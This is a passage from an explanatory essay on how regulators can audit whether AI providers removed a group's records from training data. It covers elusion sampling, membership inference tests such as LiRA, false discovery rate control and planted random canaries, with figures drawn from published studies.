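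The provider can miss fewer of the group's records by wrongly removing more of other people's, or the reverse. Most classifiers give each record a score, and the provider removes records that score above a cut-off it chooses. With a lower cut-off, the same classifier might catch 99% of the group and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. That would leave 100,000 of the group's records and remove 49.5 million of other people's, so only one in six removed records would be the group's. If the order doesn't cover wrongly removed records, the regulator has no reason to object to them. But the provider loses training data with each one, so it will lean towards a cut-off that leaves more of the group's records behind.

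The real position is worse than the table shows, for two reasons. The 95% figure comes from a test on records whose group was already known, such as passport photos with dates of birth, and the classifier may do worse on blurred snapshots from a family blog. The errors are also uneven. An age classifier will mostly miss teenagers who look like adults, and the adults it wrongly removes will mostly look like teenagers. So the 500,000 records that remain might include nearly all of the group's 17-year-olds, and a model could then go on learning about them almost as before.

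### Sampling the data that were kept

An auditor can check the 95% figure by looking at what the classifier let through. Lawyers have had a similar problem for years. In a large American lawsuit, each side must hand over its relevant documents, and software often does the sorting because there may be millions to search. To find out what the software missed, lawyers read a random sample of the documents it marked irrelevant.

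*The Grossman-Cormack Glossary of Technology-Assisted Review* (Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, 2013) defines elusion as the fraction of documents marked non-relevant that are actually relevant. An elusion sample estimates that fraction. In a removal case, the sample comes from the data the provider kept, since the classifier marked those records as not the group's.

Suppose the auditor draws 300,000 records at random from the kept data and reviewers find none from the group. By the 3/n bound from the first section, the group's records could still make up as much as 3/300,000, or 0.001%, of the kept data. That is about 10,000 of its nearly one billion records. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the group's records when they see them, the sample is equivalent to 240,000 perfect reviews, and the bound rises to 3/240,000, or about 12,500 records.

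This is a strong test by the standards of the field. The provider in the table kept 500,000 of the group's records, about one in 1,960, so a sample of 300,000 would contain about 153 of them. Reviewers who caught 80% would find about 122. This provider would have practically no chance of a clean result.

A clean sample of 300,000 pictures supports a claim that fewer than about 10,000 of the group's original 10 million remain, or 0.1%. A regulator who accepts a limit of 1% would need only 30,000 clean pictures. At ten seconds a picture, one full-time reviewer would take about 830 hours, or five months, to check the larger sample.

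A provider can remove a group's records very thoroughly and still not get a clean sample. If 5,000 of the records remain, a sample of 300,000 would contain 1.5 of them on average, and the chance of drawing none is only about 22%. Treating a single hit as failure would be harsh. One hit raises the upper limit on the group's share of the data from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or roughly 15,800 records in the billion, and the regulator can compare that figure with whatever limit it set. Reviewers can also report false hits. If they wrongly mark one adult in a thousand as a child, they will report about 300 children in a sample that contains none, so someone has to recheck every hit with better information.

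Grossman and Cormack warn that low elusion can mislead. In their example, a search of a million documents, 10,000 of them relevant, returns 1,000 documents, none relevant. Elusion, the share of the unreturned documents that are relevant, is then 1.001%, which sounds low even though the search was useless. Likewise, if a group made up only 0.0001% of a provider's data, a sample of 300,000 records could easily contain none of the group's even if the provider had removed nothing. The auditor therefore has to know how common the group was before the removal, and the simplest way to find out is to sample the original data before the provider deletes anything. Few orders are likely to allow for that, because a 30-day deletion deadline begins immediately.

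The weakest part of elusion sampling is the reviewers' ability to recognise the group's records. The method works in a lawsuit because a lawyer who reads a document can usually tell whether it is relevant. A person looking at a photograph can often recognise a small child, but is much less sure about a 17-year-old and cannot see where anybody lives. For a residence order, reviewers would have to trace each picture to its source and search for clues, which is slow. They would also tend to miss the same people the classifier missed, because the clues are absent for both. A sample from Clearview's database could therefore appear to contain no British Columbians only because the reviewers could not identify them.

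The auditor can measure how often reviewers recognize the group's records by mixing in some known to come from the group, such as photos from volunteers who live in the province, without telling the reviewers which they are. If the reviewers spot 80 of 100 volunteers, the 80% in the calculation above has some basis, provided the volunteers' pictures resemble the ones that the classifier let through. If they spot only five, the bound for a clean sample of 300,000 rises to about 200,000 records, and looking at records is not a reliable way to find this group. All of this assumes that the provider hands over the data it actually used to train the model, which is a separate problem for an auditor with inside access.

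### A European rule for what is left over

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would address leftover data by amending several EU digital laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main privacy law. The GDPR restricts the use of sensitive data, such as information about someone's health, ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation. Companies that train models on scraped text cannot easily keep all such data out.

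The Commission's text would allow this on certain conditions. A developer would have to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data. If it still found some in its training sets or in the model itself, it would have to remove them. If removal took disproportionate effort, it would instead have to prevent the data from being used to produce outputs or reaching third parties.

In the first section's terms, that last option requires only that the model not output the data, rather than that the data be absent from training. A developer could meet it with a filter. Retraining a large model is so expensive that many developers would presumably call it disproportionate, so this option might become the usual one. The duty to remove applies to data that the developer has identified. The text does not set a residual share or require anything like an elusion sample, so a developer that searches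 less thoroughly will have less to remove, as long as its initial measures were adequate. The rule also would not help with most of the orders described so far, because the GDPR does not count age or country of residence as sensitive data.

To remove one ethnic group's records, a provider would first have to guess the ethnicity of everyone in the dataset, which would create new sensitive data about each person. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act already makes an exception of this general kind by letting developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The law professor Douwe Korff argues that the exception weakens protection where people need it most, according to *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), a summary of his October paper by the law firm Lawgent.

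The Digital Omnibus was still going through the legislative process when Lawgent published that summary in November 2026, so the rule on leftover sensitive data is not yet law and may change. The Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data has already been withdrawn. Under it, information would not have counted as personal for a company that had no reasonable means of identifying the person. Korff welcomes the withdrawal but warns that attempts to revive the change continue. It could have mattered a good deal to a company like Clearview, which could have argued that the law did not apply to a picture because it could not tell who was in it.

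## How well can a test tell whether one record was used?

An auditor who lacks the training dataset, or does not trust the provider's copy of it, can run membership inference on the model instead. This method relies on the fact that a model usually predicts its training records better than similar records it did not train on. The difference is small, and many other things also affect how easy a record is to predict.

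### Why a simple cut-off fails

The loss measures how badly a model predicts a record. If a speech model gives the correct transcript a probability p, its loss is −ln(p), which is 0.11 when p is 90% and 0.69 when p is 50%. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and testers usually average the loss over all the tokens in a document.

The simplest test flags a record as training data if its loss falls below a cut-off. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried it on a model that sorts small photographs into ten classes, using 25,000 photographs the model had trained on and 25,000 it had not. (Researchers call these tests attacks because an outsider could use one to learn, for example, that someone's scan was in a hospital's dataset.) The test was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for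 random guessing. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where the test should have been most reliable, only 48% had been used in training, because those photographs were easy for the model whether or not it had trained on them.

The voice assistant from the first section would have the same problem. Almost any speech model can transcribe an adult clearly saying "play music". A recording of a child with a cold asking for an obscure song will have a high loss even if the model trained on it. A test with one cut-off for everybody would label the adult's recording as used and the child's as unused.

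### Reference models and the likelihood ratio

A better test asks how well the model would have predicted this particular record without training on it. To find out, the tester trains reference models, which are stand-ins for the provider's model, some with the record in their training data and some without it. Carlini and colleagues built the best-known test of this kind, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which works as follows:

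1. Collect a pool of records and train many reference models, for example 256, each on a random half of the pool. Each record is then a member for half of the models and a non-member for the rest.
2. Take one record and note the probability p that each reference model gives to the correct answer. Convert it to a logit, φ = ln(p / (1 − p)), because logits roughly follow a bell curve and probabilities do not.
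3. Fit one bell curve to the logits from models that trained on the record, with mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in. Fit another to the logits from the other models, with μ_out and σ_out.
4. Compute the logit φ of the provider's model on the same record, and divide the heights of the two curves at that point:

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out)

Here N(φ; μ, σ) is the height at φ of a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A ratio Λ above 1 is evidence that the provider used the record.

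Suppose the record is the child's request for the obscure song. Reference models trained on it have an average logit of 3.0, a confidence of about 95%. The others average 2.0, or about 88%, and both standard deviations are 0.5. The provider's model gives the correct transcript a probability of 94%, so its logit is 2.75. The curves have heights of 0.70 and 0.26 there, so their ratio, Λ, is about 2.7.

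For the adult's "play music" recording, suppose the averages are 5.1 and 5.0 with the same spread. The provider's model gives 99.3% confidence, so the ratio is just under 1 and provides no evidence either way. The simple loss test would have ranked this recording as the more likely of the two to have been used.

A ratio of 2.7 is still too weak to support an accusation. To hold the false positive rate for the child's recording at 1%, the auditor can flag it only if the logit is above 3.16, which means a confidence of about 96% and a ratio of about 14. A model trained on the recording would exceed that threshold only 37% of the time.

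Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots power against the false positive rate. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the child's example, which compares models that did and did not train on the recording, the AUC is 0.92. A test can therefore have a high AUC and still miss most members at a false positive rate a regulator could accept.

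Carlini and colleagues make the same point about average accuracy with two hypothetical tests. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first could support a finding about anyone. They therefore recommend reporting power, the share of members a test detects, at a low false positive rate such as 0.1%. At that rate, LiRA detected 8.4% of the members in the photograph experiment and the loss test detected none, although their average accuracies were much closer, at 64% and 59%.

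LiRA's results also depend on how the provider trained the model. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that LiRA's advantage shrinks considerably when developers use standard techniques to keep a model from fitting its training records too closely. The records LiRA flagged at very low false positive rates also varied from run to run. The paper recommends using LiRA to rank records by risk rather than to identify a small set of training records from a single run.

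### Large language models

Each reference model for the photographs took about six minutes to train. For a large language model, each one can cost about as much as the original, so most researchers have used tests that don't need them. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran such tests on models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found that most did barely better than guessing. They attributed this to the models having trained on an enormous amount of text with few passes over it, and to so much web text repeating other text that the boundary between members and non-members is blurred. They also found that where earlier tests had seemed to succeed, the members and non-members often came from different periods.

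*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed that flaw. It used language models whose developers had published the training data, its shuffled order and copies of the model saved partway through training. For each saved copy, text the model had already trained on counted as a member, and text that came later in the order counted as a non-member. Because the data had been shuffled, the two groups were alike in every other way. None of the six published tests beat chance by a statistically significant margin in AUC on models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

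These results left open whether the tests were weak or whether training on one document leaves too little trace. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by running LiRA with more than 4,000 reference models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on web text. When they trained models the way developers usually do, with one pass over an amount of text suited to the model's size, LiRA beat guessing at every size. But its highest AUC was 0.699, for a model of 85 million parameters, and its AUC for the largest model was only 0.553.

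Verdicts on individual records were also unstable. Hayes and colleagues found that retraining with the data in a different random order could change a "member" verdict to "non-member". For one model, 713 of the 1,000 documents with the highest scores were members, compared with half of the whole pool.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues measured the trace of a single document more directly in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (October 2026). They used OLMo 2 1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the model's training data and recipe. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and chose one document from each pair at random to add to the training data. They then repeated a late stage of the official training with the chosen documents inserted. The model from the institute's own run of that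 stage was a nearly perfect reference, because it had processed the same text in the same order apart from the insertions.

The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model. The model trained once on one document from each pair, and the other was held out. Training on a document made its average token about 2% more probable, relative to the held-out partner. The effect was clear on average, since the document used in training gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. But the gain varied so much between documents that the AUC was 0.767, and at a 1% false positive rate the test detected only 3.8% of the training documents. A refined score that accounts for the random noise in each document detected 8.8%.

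If an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the provider used a particular document, a test with 3.8% power raises that chance to 79% when it flags the document and lowers it only to 49.3% when it does not. A clean result on one record is therefore almost no evidence that the provider didn't use it.

Flags also become less reliable as a provider removes more of a group's data. Banaei and colleagues calculate that if only 0.2% of the documents tested were in the training data, more than 99 in 100 flagged documents would be false alarms. An auditor is in about that position when a provider has removed nearly all of a group's records. The calculation also assumes a false positive rate of 1%, which is hard to ensure in practice. Combining many weak results can give stronger evidence about a whole collection, but that requires a different kind of test.

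Many current models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and there appears to be no published test that uses reference models of that size. Besides the cost, there is a problem with the reference itself. The ideal reference for checking a removal is a model trained in the same way without the group's records, and a provider that had such a model could release it instead of using unlearning.

### What makes a record easier to detect

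Repetition has the clearest effect on detection. When Banaei and colleagues inserted research papers different numbers of times, power at a 1% false positive rate was 6% for one copy, 14% for two, 41% for four and 79% for eight, although each of the larger figures rests on only about 100 pairs. A family photo copied by dozens of websites should therefore be easier to detect than one on a single blog. But if the provider removes all the copies except one it overlooked, the signal could fall to that of a single copy.

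Several passes over the same data have a similar effect. In one experiment by Hayes and colleagues, the test's AUC was 0.620 for a model that made one pass over a dataset, and 0.744 for a model of the same size that made two passes over half of the dataset and so processed the same amount of text. Ten passes raised the AUC for a larger model from 0.573 to 0.797. But at very low false positive rates, the extra passes did not increase the test's power and sometimes reduced it.

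For a fixed amount of training text, larger models were easier to test. The amount of text had a less regular effect. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about 1 million documents and was below 0.7 with much smaller or much larger datasets.

A provider may also continue training its old model on permitted data, as in the case marked "arguable" in the first section's table. This weakens the trace but doesn't reliably erase it. In the OLMo experiment, documents inserted early in the stage kept at most 21% of their initial effect by its end. After the institute's usual final steps, which teach the model to follow instructions and answer well, about 89% of the average effect remained, and power at a 1% false positive rate was 4.7%, no lower than before.

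The auditor also needs the record in the form that the provider used. Some research papers in the OLMo experiment went into training as text from their source files. When the experimenters tested for them using text extracted from PDFs instead, the measured effect was only about a third as large. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a paraphrased record may keep the sensitive information but no longer match the original text. A parent who gives a regulator a home copy of a child's recording could get a negative result because the provider had compressed or trimmed its own copy before training.

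LiRA and the language-model tests described here also require access to the probabilities that the model assigns to the correct answer or to each token. An auditor can compute these with a copy of the model or get them through a programming interface that reports them. A customer who sees only finished replies cannot run these tests. Carlini and colleagues mention tests that use only a model's final answer, but leave open whether those work at low false positive rates.

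A record is much easier to detect if it was used in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, often with several passes. A company might do this to adapt a general model to its customers' messages. The tester can also use the original model as a ready-made reference, because it never trained on the specialised data.

*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) improves the comparison between the two models. Earlier tests averaged the change in loss over the whole text. The researchers compared the losses on 10 million tokens and found that a few extreme values dominate this average. These values come mostly from specialist terms that appear throughout the fine-tuning data, so the model also improves on them in texts outside that data. The new test slides a short window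 along the text, a few tokens at a time, and checks at each position whether the fine-tuned model has the lower loss. Each window counts as one vote, however large the difference, so a single extreme token has little effect on the result. The test combines the votes from windows of several lengths.

| Model and test | What the tester has | AUC | Power at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
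| OLMo 2 1B, document used once, tests without a reference | Token probabilities | 0.57 at best | 1.6% at best |
| The same, with a reference trained on the data in another order | Token probabilities of both models | 0.745 | 3.7% |
| The same, with the institute's matching run as the reference | Token probabilities of both models | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuned models, best earlier test | Token probabilities of both models | 0.754 | 5.2% |
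| Fine-tuned models, window-based test | Token probabilities of both models | 0.839 | 14.6% |

The fine-tuning figures are averages over eleven datasets. Even the window-based test misses about 85% of the records a provider used, but for fine-tuned models it doesn't require the tester to train any reference models.

### Do the tests work equally well for every group?

Removal orders apply to groups, and some groups' records are easier to detect than others'. *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability* (2019) reports that photographs of people from minority groups were easier to detect in a dataset of faces. *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks* (2019) shows that vulnerability differs between groups in both synthetic and real data, and argues for measuring risk separately for each group.

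Wei, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, isolated the effect of rarity. They fine-tuned language models on emails from the energy company Enron, many of which contain phone numbers. Houston's area code, 713, appears 135,307 times in the emails, and Allentown's, 484, appears once. The researchers picked 1% of the training emails at random for removal. They then replaced those emails with copies that differed only in having 484 as the area code and repeated the experiment, so any difference in the results would come from the rare code. In a third version, they removed real emails with the rarest codes.

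Each model's score is how much higher a test's AUC for detecting the removed emails is on that model than on a retrained one, as a fraction of the retrained model's AUC. A score of zero means the test does equally well on both. Before any unlearning, GPT-2, a small language model, scored 0.19 for the random emails, 0.28 for the copies with the rare code, and 0.34 for the real emails with rare codes.

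One unlearning method, which retrains only the last few layers of the model, cut the score for random emails to 0.027. A provider could present that as success, but the score for the real emails with rare codes was 0.124, more than four times as high. If the retrained model's AUC were 0.50, those scores would correspond to AUCs of about 0.51 and 0.56. Across six unlearning methods, three tests and three datasets, the gap between rare and random records was at least 20% in most cases. The exceptions were mainly where a method had damaged the model so much that the removed emails became harder to predict than they would be after retraining.

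Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in medical data. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, they report that tests could identify some patients almost perfectly even when the average result was close to guessing. Patients from under-represented groups, whether defined by disease, race, insurance or sex, were more likely to be easily identified. According to Nature Asia's summary, this is because their data are more distinctive.

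Belonging to a minority is only a rough guide to how easily a test can detect that a person's record was used. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, trained 200 small classifiers on top of existing chest X-ray models, each on a random half of the patients. How easily a program could read a patient's sex, race or age from the model's internal representation of the X-ray had essentially no relation to how easily a test could detect that patient. Detection did depend on the classifier's size, the length of training and how unusual the patient's X-rays were. With one of the X-ray models, the test's AUC was 0.694 for a simple classifier and 0.907 for a larger one trained for 30 passes, though the two classifiers were about equally good at diagnosis.

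An auditor therefore cannot assume that a test has the same power for the group named in an order as for the average person. Children made 2% of the voice assistant's recordings, and their speech differs from adults', so their recordings may be easier to detect than average. A provider that checked its unlearning on random customers could then report a good score while the children's recordings remained detectable. But the residents of one country may write and look much like their neighbours across the border, so a test may have no extra power for them.

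An auditor who relies on a test's average power can underestimate how many records a provider used, because power varies by type of document. In the OLMo experiment, Banaei and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each type, with a 1% false positive rate in each. Average power was 16.5%, but it was 52% for posts from question-and-answer websites and 5.5% for full research papers. Suppose an auditor tests 200 research papers, all of which the provider used. If the auditor assumes the average power, they would expect to flag 33 papers but would flag about 11. After correcting for false positives, they would conclude that the provider had used only about 29% of the papers.

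The remedy is to measure power on the group itself, using some of its records that are known members and others that are known non-members. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) adapted LiRA to compare each record only with others from the same group. It scored the test on each group by averaging the test's power and the share of non-members it correctly cleared, then measured the gap between the most and least exposed groups. The differences between groups remained after averaging over 20 runs, even for small groups.

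Power can also vary within a group. If unusual records are the easiest to detect, as the X-ray results suggest, the adult-looking teenagers whom an age classifier misses would probably be among the hardest for membership inference to find. The auditor's test would then be weakest on the records that the provider was most likely to have failed to remove.

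## Can false accusations be kept rare?

The power figures in the previous section are for a known false positive rate, usually 1%. The researchers could set that rate because they knew which records their models had trained on. An auditor testing a company's model doesn't know this, and may flag unused records far more than 1% of the time.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, argue that outsiders cannot fix this with better tests. They imagine a developer whose dataset includes a certain record. The developer either removes the record before training or trains on everything. The false positive rate is the probability that the test flags the record as training data when it was removed, taken over all the models that training without it might produce.

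Measuring a test's rate of false accusations requires training many models without the disputed record. An outsider cannot do this without knowing the rest of the training data and the training procedure, and it would be too expensive for a large model anyway. Zhang and colleagues do not object to these tests in a laboratory, where researchers control the data and can retrain, but they do object to using them as proof against a finished commercial model.

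### Three substitutes for the missing models

Auditors usually estimate a test's false positive rate on a calibration set, a collection of records known not to be in the model's training data. Records created after the provider finished collecting its data are an obvious choice. If the test flags 1% of them, the auditor reports a false positive rate of 1%.

Zhang and colleagues give a toy example in which an auditor underestimates the false positive rate. Suppose that half of all models trained without a certain record happen to predict it perfectly, while every model predicts the other unused records badly. An auditor who tries the test on those other records finds no false positives, but the actual false positive rate for this record is 50%. The auditor has only one model and cannot tell whether it was trained without the record and predicts it perfectly by chance.

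Later records also differ from earlier ones, a problem statisticians call distribution shift. To measure how much this matters, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built classifiers that guess membership from the text without querying a model. One of their benchmarks, WikiMIA, uses Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as members and pages about events after the start of 2023 as non-members. At a 5% false positive rate, the best published test found 43.2% of the members. A program that only checked whether a page mentioned a date in 2023 or later found 52.3%, and one that looked at which words appeared found 94.7%.

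The blind classifiers beat the best published tests on all eight benchmarks, though sometimes by less than a percentage point. A test that does well on one of these benchmarks may therefore be detecting the age of the text.

An auditor of the voice assistant would have the same trouble. Recordings that children make after the cut-off mention songs and toys that did not exist before, so they will probably be harder for a speech model to transcribe. Compared with them, an older recording of a child asking for the dinosaur song would look like training data even if the company had never trained on it.

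An auditor can check for this kind of shift by repeating the audit on a second model that certainly did not train on the suspect records. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this for models that make predictions from tables of data. Any success on the second model must come from differences between the two sets of records, so only the extra success on the first model counts as evidence. This catches gross errors, but it leaves a milder form of the original problem, because the auditor has to find a second model that would react to the records as the first would if it had never trained on them.

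The second substitute tries to remove the shift by choosing members and non-members that resemble each other, such as records from just before and just after the cut-off. Das and colleagues examined such a benchmark, made of research papers posted in February and March 2023. The March papers were still about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a tag from the template of a conference with a deadline that month. The matching removed most of the shift, but the tests also lost most of their power. At a 1% false positive rate, the best test found 2.5% of the members, and a blind classifier found 2.7%.

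Zhang and colleagues add that this approach can only support claims about data from just before the cut-off. A removal order covers years of children's recordings, but the auditor would learn something about only one month of them. The official cut-off may also be wrong, because some developers keep updating a model without changing the date. A provider that last copied a website a year before the cut-off would have none of the site's later pages, so a test on those pages would find nothing even if the provider had used all the older ones.

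The third substitute is an unpublished counterpart. A newspaper could keep earlier drafts of an article and later show that a model predicts the published version much better than the drafts. But drafts usually differ in quality from the final text, and a model might predict polished prose better even if it never trained on it.

A deeper problem is that publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its training data, the model would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version with Leo Osborne in it, because it trained on encyclopedia pages, reviews and fan fiction about Harry Potter. A fair comparison would require replacing Harry with Leo everywhere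 on the internet and training the model again.

This last objection is weaker for some of the data in removal orders. Few people quote a child's request to a smart speaker, so the request has little effect on the rest of the training data. Photographs and public posts are more like the Harry Potter case, because other people copy, caption and reply to them.

### Unused records that resemble used ones

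A test can have a low false positive rate on average but a high one on records similar to those it flags. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, showed this for five tests on image classifiers. They took the photographs that each test was most confident the model had trained on, and searched a separate public dataset for the most similar photograph of the same kind of object. The model had trained on none of these lookalikes, but the tests had a high false positive rate on them.

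One test's false positive rate was 0.003% on ordinary unused photographs and roughly 5.5% on the lookalikes, about 1,800 times as high. On the same model, the rate for LiRA, the likelihood-ratio test from the previous section, rose from 0.034% to about 1.1%. Rezaei and Liu chose the closest lookalikes they could find, so these figures reflect a bad case rather than a typical one. They tested only small image classifiers, and large language models may behave differently.

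The paper describes how this would play out in court. An auditor presents a list of records that the company allegedly used, with evidence that the auditor's test has a very low false positive rate. The company finds pictures that resemble the ones on the list, shows that it could not have trained on them, and asks the judge to run the test on those. The test flags many of them, so the auditor's case fails.

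Forensic scientists have faced a similar problem with DNA. Some genetic variants are more common in one ethnic group than another, so an analyst who calculates the chance of a coincidental match has to consider the relevant population. Rezaei and Liu argue that an auditor who flags a photograph of someone from an Amazonian tribe should likewise measure false positives on other photographs from that tribe, not on photographs of white Americans.

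The risk of a false accusation is greatest for groups whose records look alike. School photos of thirty pupils in the same uniform against the same backdrop are nearly identical. Suppose a deletion order covers children under 18, and the provider lawfully keeps the photo of the one pupil who has turned 18. A test might then flag the other 29 photos as still in use, although the provider deleted them.

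If the picture the provider kept had belonged to a 17-year-old, the same flags would have picked out 29 wrong records, but the conclusion about the provider would have been right. Rezaei and Liu suggest that current tests are better at detecting that a model has memorised a cluster of similar records than at identifying which record in the cluster it used. This helps an auditor check a removal order only when every record in the cluster belongs to the group.

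### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose the auditor somehow has a test with a guaranteed false positive rate of 1% and a power of 15%, about what the best test achieved on fine-tuned models in the previous section. The auditor runs it on all 10,000 of a group's records, of which the provider has failed to remove 100. The test flags 15 of those 100. It also flags 1% of the 9,900 that the provider did remove, which is 99. Only 15 of the 114 flags, or 13%, are right.

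The share of correct flags depends heavily on how many records the provider left behind, a quantity that statisticians call the base rate:

| Records remaining out of 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 750 | 50 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 90 | 63% |
| 100 | 15 | 99 | 13% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 99.9 | 1.5% |

In general, if r is the share of the tested records that remain in the training data,

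share of flags that are right = (power × r) / (power × r + false positive rate × (1 − r))

*Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) uses this quantity to judge tests, but most researchers have not. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) reports that, with rare exceptions, papers give results for equal numbers of members and non-members, which corresponds to the top row of the table. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) recalculated published results assuming that only 10% of the tested records were members. At least 95% of flags were still correct in only 16 of 61 combinations of a test and a dataset. A few of those reached that level by flagging almost nothing, and in one, the test identified a single member.

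The lower rows apply when a provider has mostly obeyed a removal order. To get 95% of the flags right when 100 of the 10,000 records remain, the auditor would need a false positive rate of about 0.008%, or one false flag in 12,500 unused records, with the same 15% power. Tightening the cut-off that far would also greatly reduce the power.

### Limiting the share of false flags

The auditor can aim directly at the right-hand column of the table. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flags that are wrong, and statisticians have a standard procedure for keeping it below a chosen level. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, adapted it to membership inference. The basic version has three steps:

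1. Score every tested record and every record in a calibration set of n non-members. For each tested record, count the calibration records that look at least as much like training data. Call this count c.
2. Give the tested record the p-value (c + 1) / (n + 1). A record that looks more like training data than all 9,999 records in a calibration set gets a p-value of 0.0001.
3. Sort the m tested records by p-value, smallest first. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no more than k/m times the chosen error level, and flag the first k records.

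With 10,000 tested records and an error level of 10%, the auditor can flag 15 records only if the fifteenth-smallest p-value is at most 0.00015. An unused record has at most a 0.00015 chance of getting a p-value that small. If 9,900 of the tested records were unused, on average at most about 1.5 of them would do so, which is the intended 10% of the 15 flagged. The calibration set also needs at least 6,666 records, because a smaller one cannot produce a p-value that small.

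In experiments, the procedure kept false flags below the chosen limit. With an error level of 5%, Liu and colleagues measured 4.94% false flags on one language model, compared with 13.11% for an earlier method. Zhao and colleagues tested small image classifiers with a limit of 15%, using records of which half were unused, and measured 14.5% false flags. They also applied the method to models after unlearning, where it controlled the share of records wrongly reported as still present.

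Limiting false accusations reduces a method's power to detect members. When Liu and colleagues set the error level at 10%, their method found between 0.5% and 6% of the members, depending on the model and the score. They tested it on WikiMIA, whose members are at least six years older than its non-members, so even some of this power may come from differences in date. The method improves on the standard procedure by estimating what share of the tested records are members and shrinking the p-values to match. The p-values halve if half the records are members but shrink by only 1% if 1% are, which hardly helps an auditor checking whether a few records remain.

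The guarantee also requires that an unused record be equally likely to land at any rank among the calibration records. This holds only if the calibration records are interchangeable with the unused records under test, so that nothing would distinguish the two kinds if they were shuffled together. Liu and colleagues suggest using data from after the model's cut-off, which is the first of the substitutes that Zhang and colleagues reject, and they acknowledge that a large difference between the two sets may invalidate the guarantee. For the voice assistant, the calibration set would have to consist of children's recordings that the company never used, from the same years and made on the same devices.

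A provider could create such a set by holding back a random twentieth of every user's recordings before training. The random choice would make the two sets interchangeable. But the provider would have to do this before anyone ordered a removal, and the auditor would have to trust that the provider never trained on the recordings it held back.

### Planting a record before collection

An auditor who makes the random choice does not have to rely on the provider, which is why Zhang and colleagues recommend planted records. In their example, a news publisher adds a nine-digit number, chosen at random from a billion equally likely possibilities, to each article before posting it. If the publisher later suspects that a model trained on an article, it calculates the model's loss on the number it used and on all the alternatives, and ranks them from lowest loss to highest. If the number it used is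 near the top, that is evidence that the model trained on the article.

The false positive rate of this test is at most k/N. If the publisher draws a record at random from N candidates, a model that never trained on it ranks it in the top k with at most that probability. To see why, take any model whose training the draw did not affect, and rank the N candidates by their loss. The ranking would be the same whichever candidate the publisher had drawn. At most k candidates can occupy the top k places, and each of the N was equally likely to be drawn, so the probability that the drawn record is among those k is at most k/N. This holds for every unexposed model, however oddly it behaves, so it also holds on average over all the models that training might have produced.

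A publisher who wants a false positive rate of 1% therefore accuses the developer only if the number ranks among the first 10 million of the billion possible numbers. The publisher can avoid running a billion queries by comparing the real number with 999 others drawn at random. A model that was never exposed to the real number will rank it first with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000.

This proof doesn't require knowing the training data, the training procedure or the model's usual behaviour, and it covers the unlucky models in the toy example. It does require that the draw be truly random, with every candidate equally likely, and that the draw affect the model only through the planted record. Harry Potter's name fails the second condition because millions of people repeated it. A meaningless number hidden in a web page's code should meet it, because nobody reads or quotes the number.

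An auditor can also combine many planted records. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes a scheme in which the owner of a document collection plants strings in it before release, then later compares the average probability that a model gives them with the average for matched control strings. The scheme's false positive rate is reliable only with many strings, whereas the k/N limit holds even for one.

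Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence, long passages extracted from the model and watermarks. To watermark its text, a publisher favours words from a secret, randomly chosen list, and models trained on the text show the same preference. Watermarks suit a publisher who controls the wording, but a regulator can't rewrite the messages that a country's residents send.

### Marking your own data

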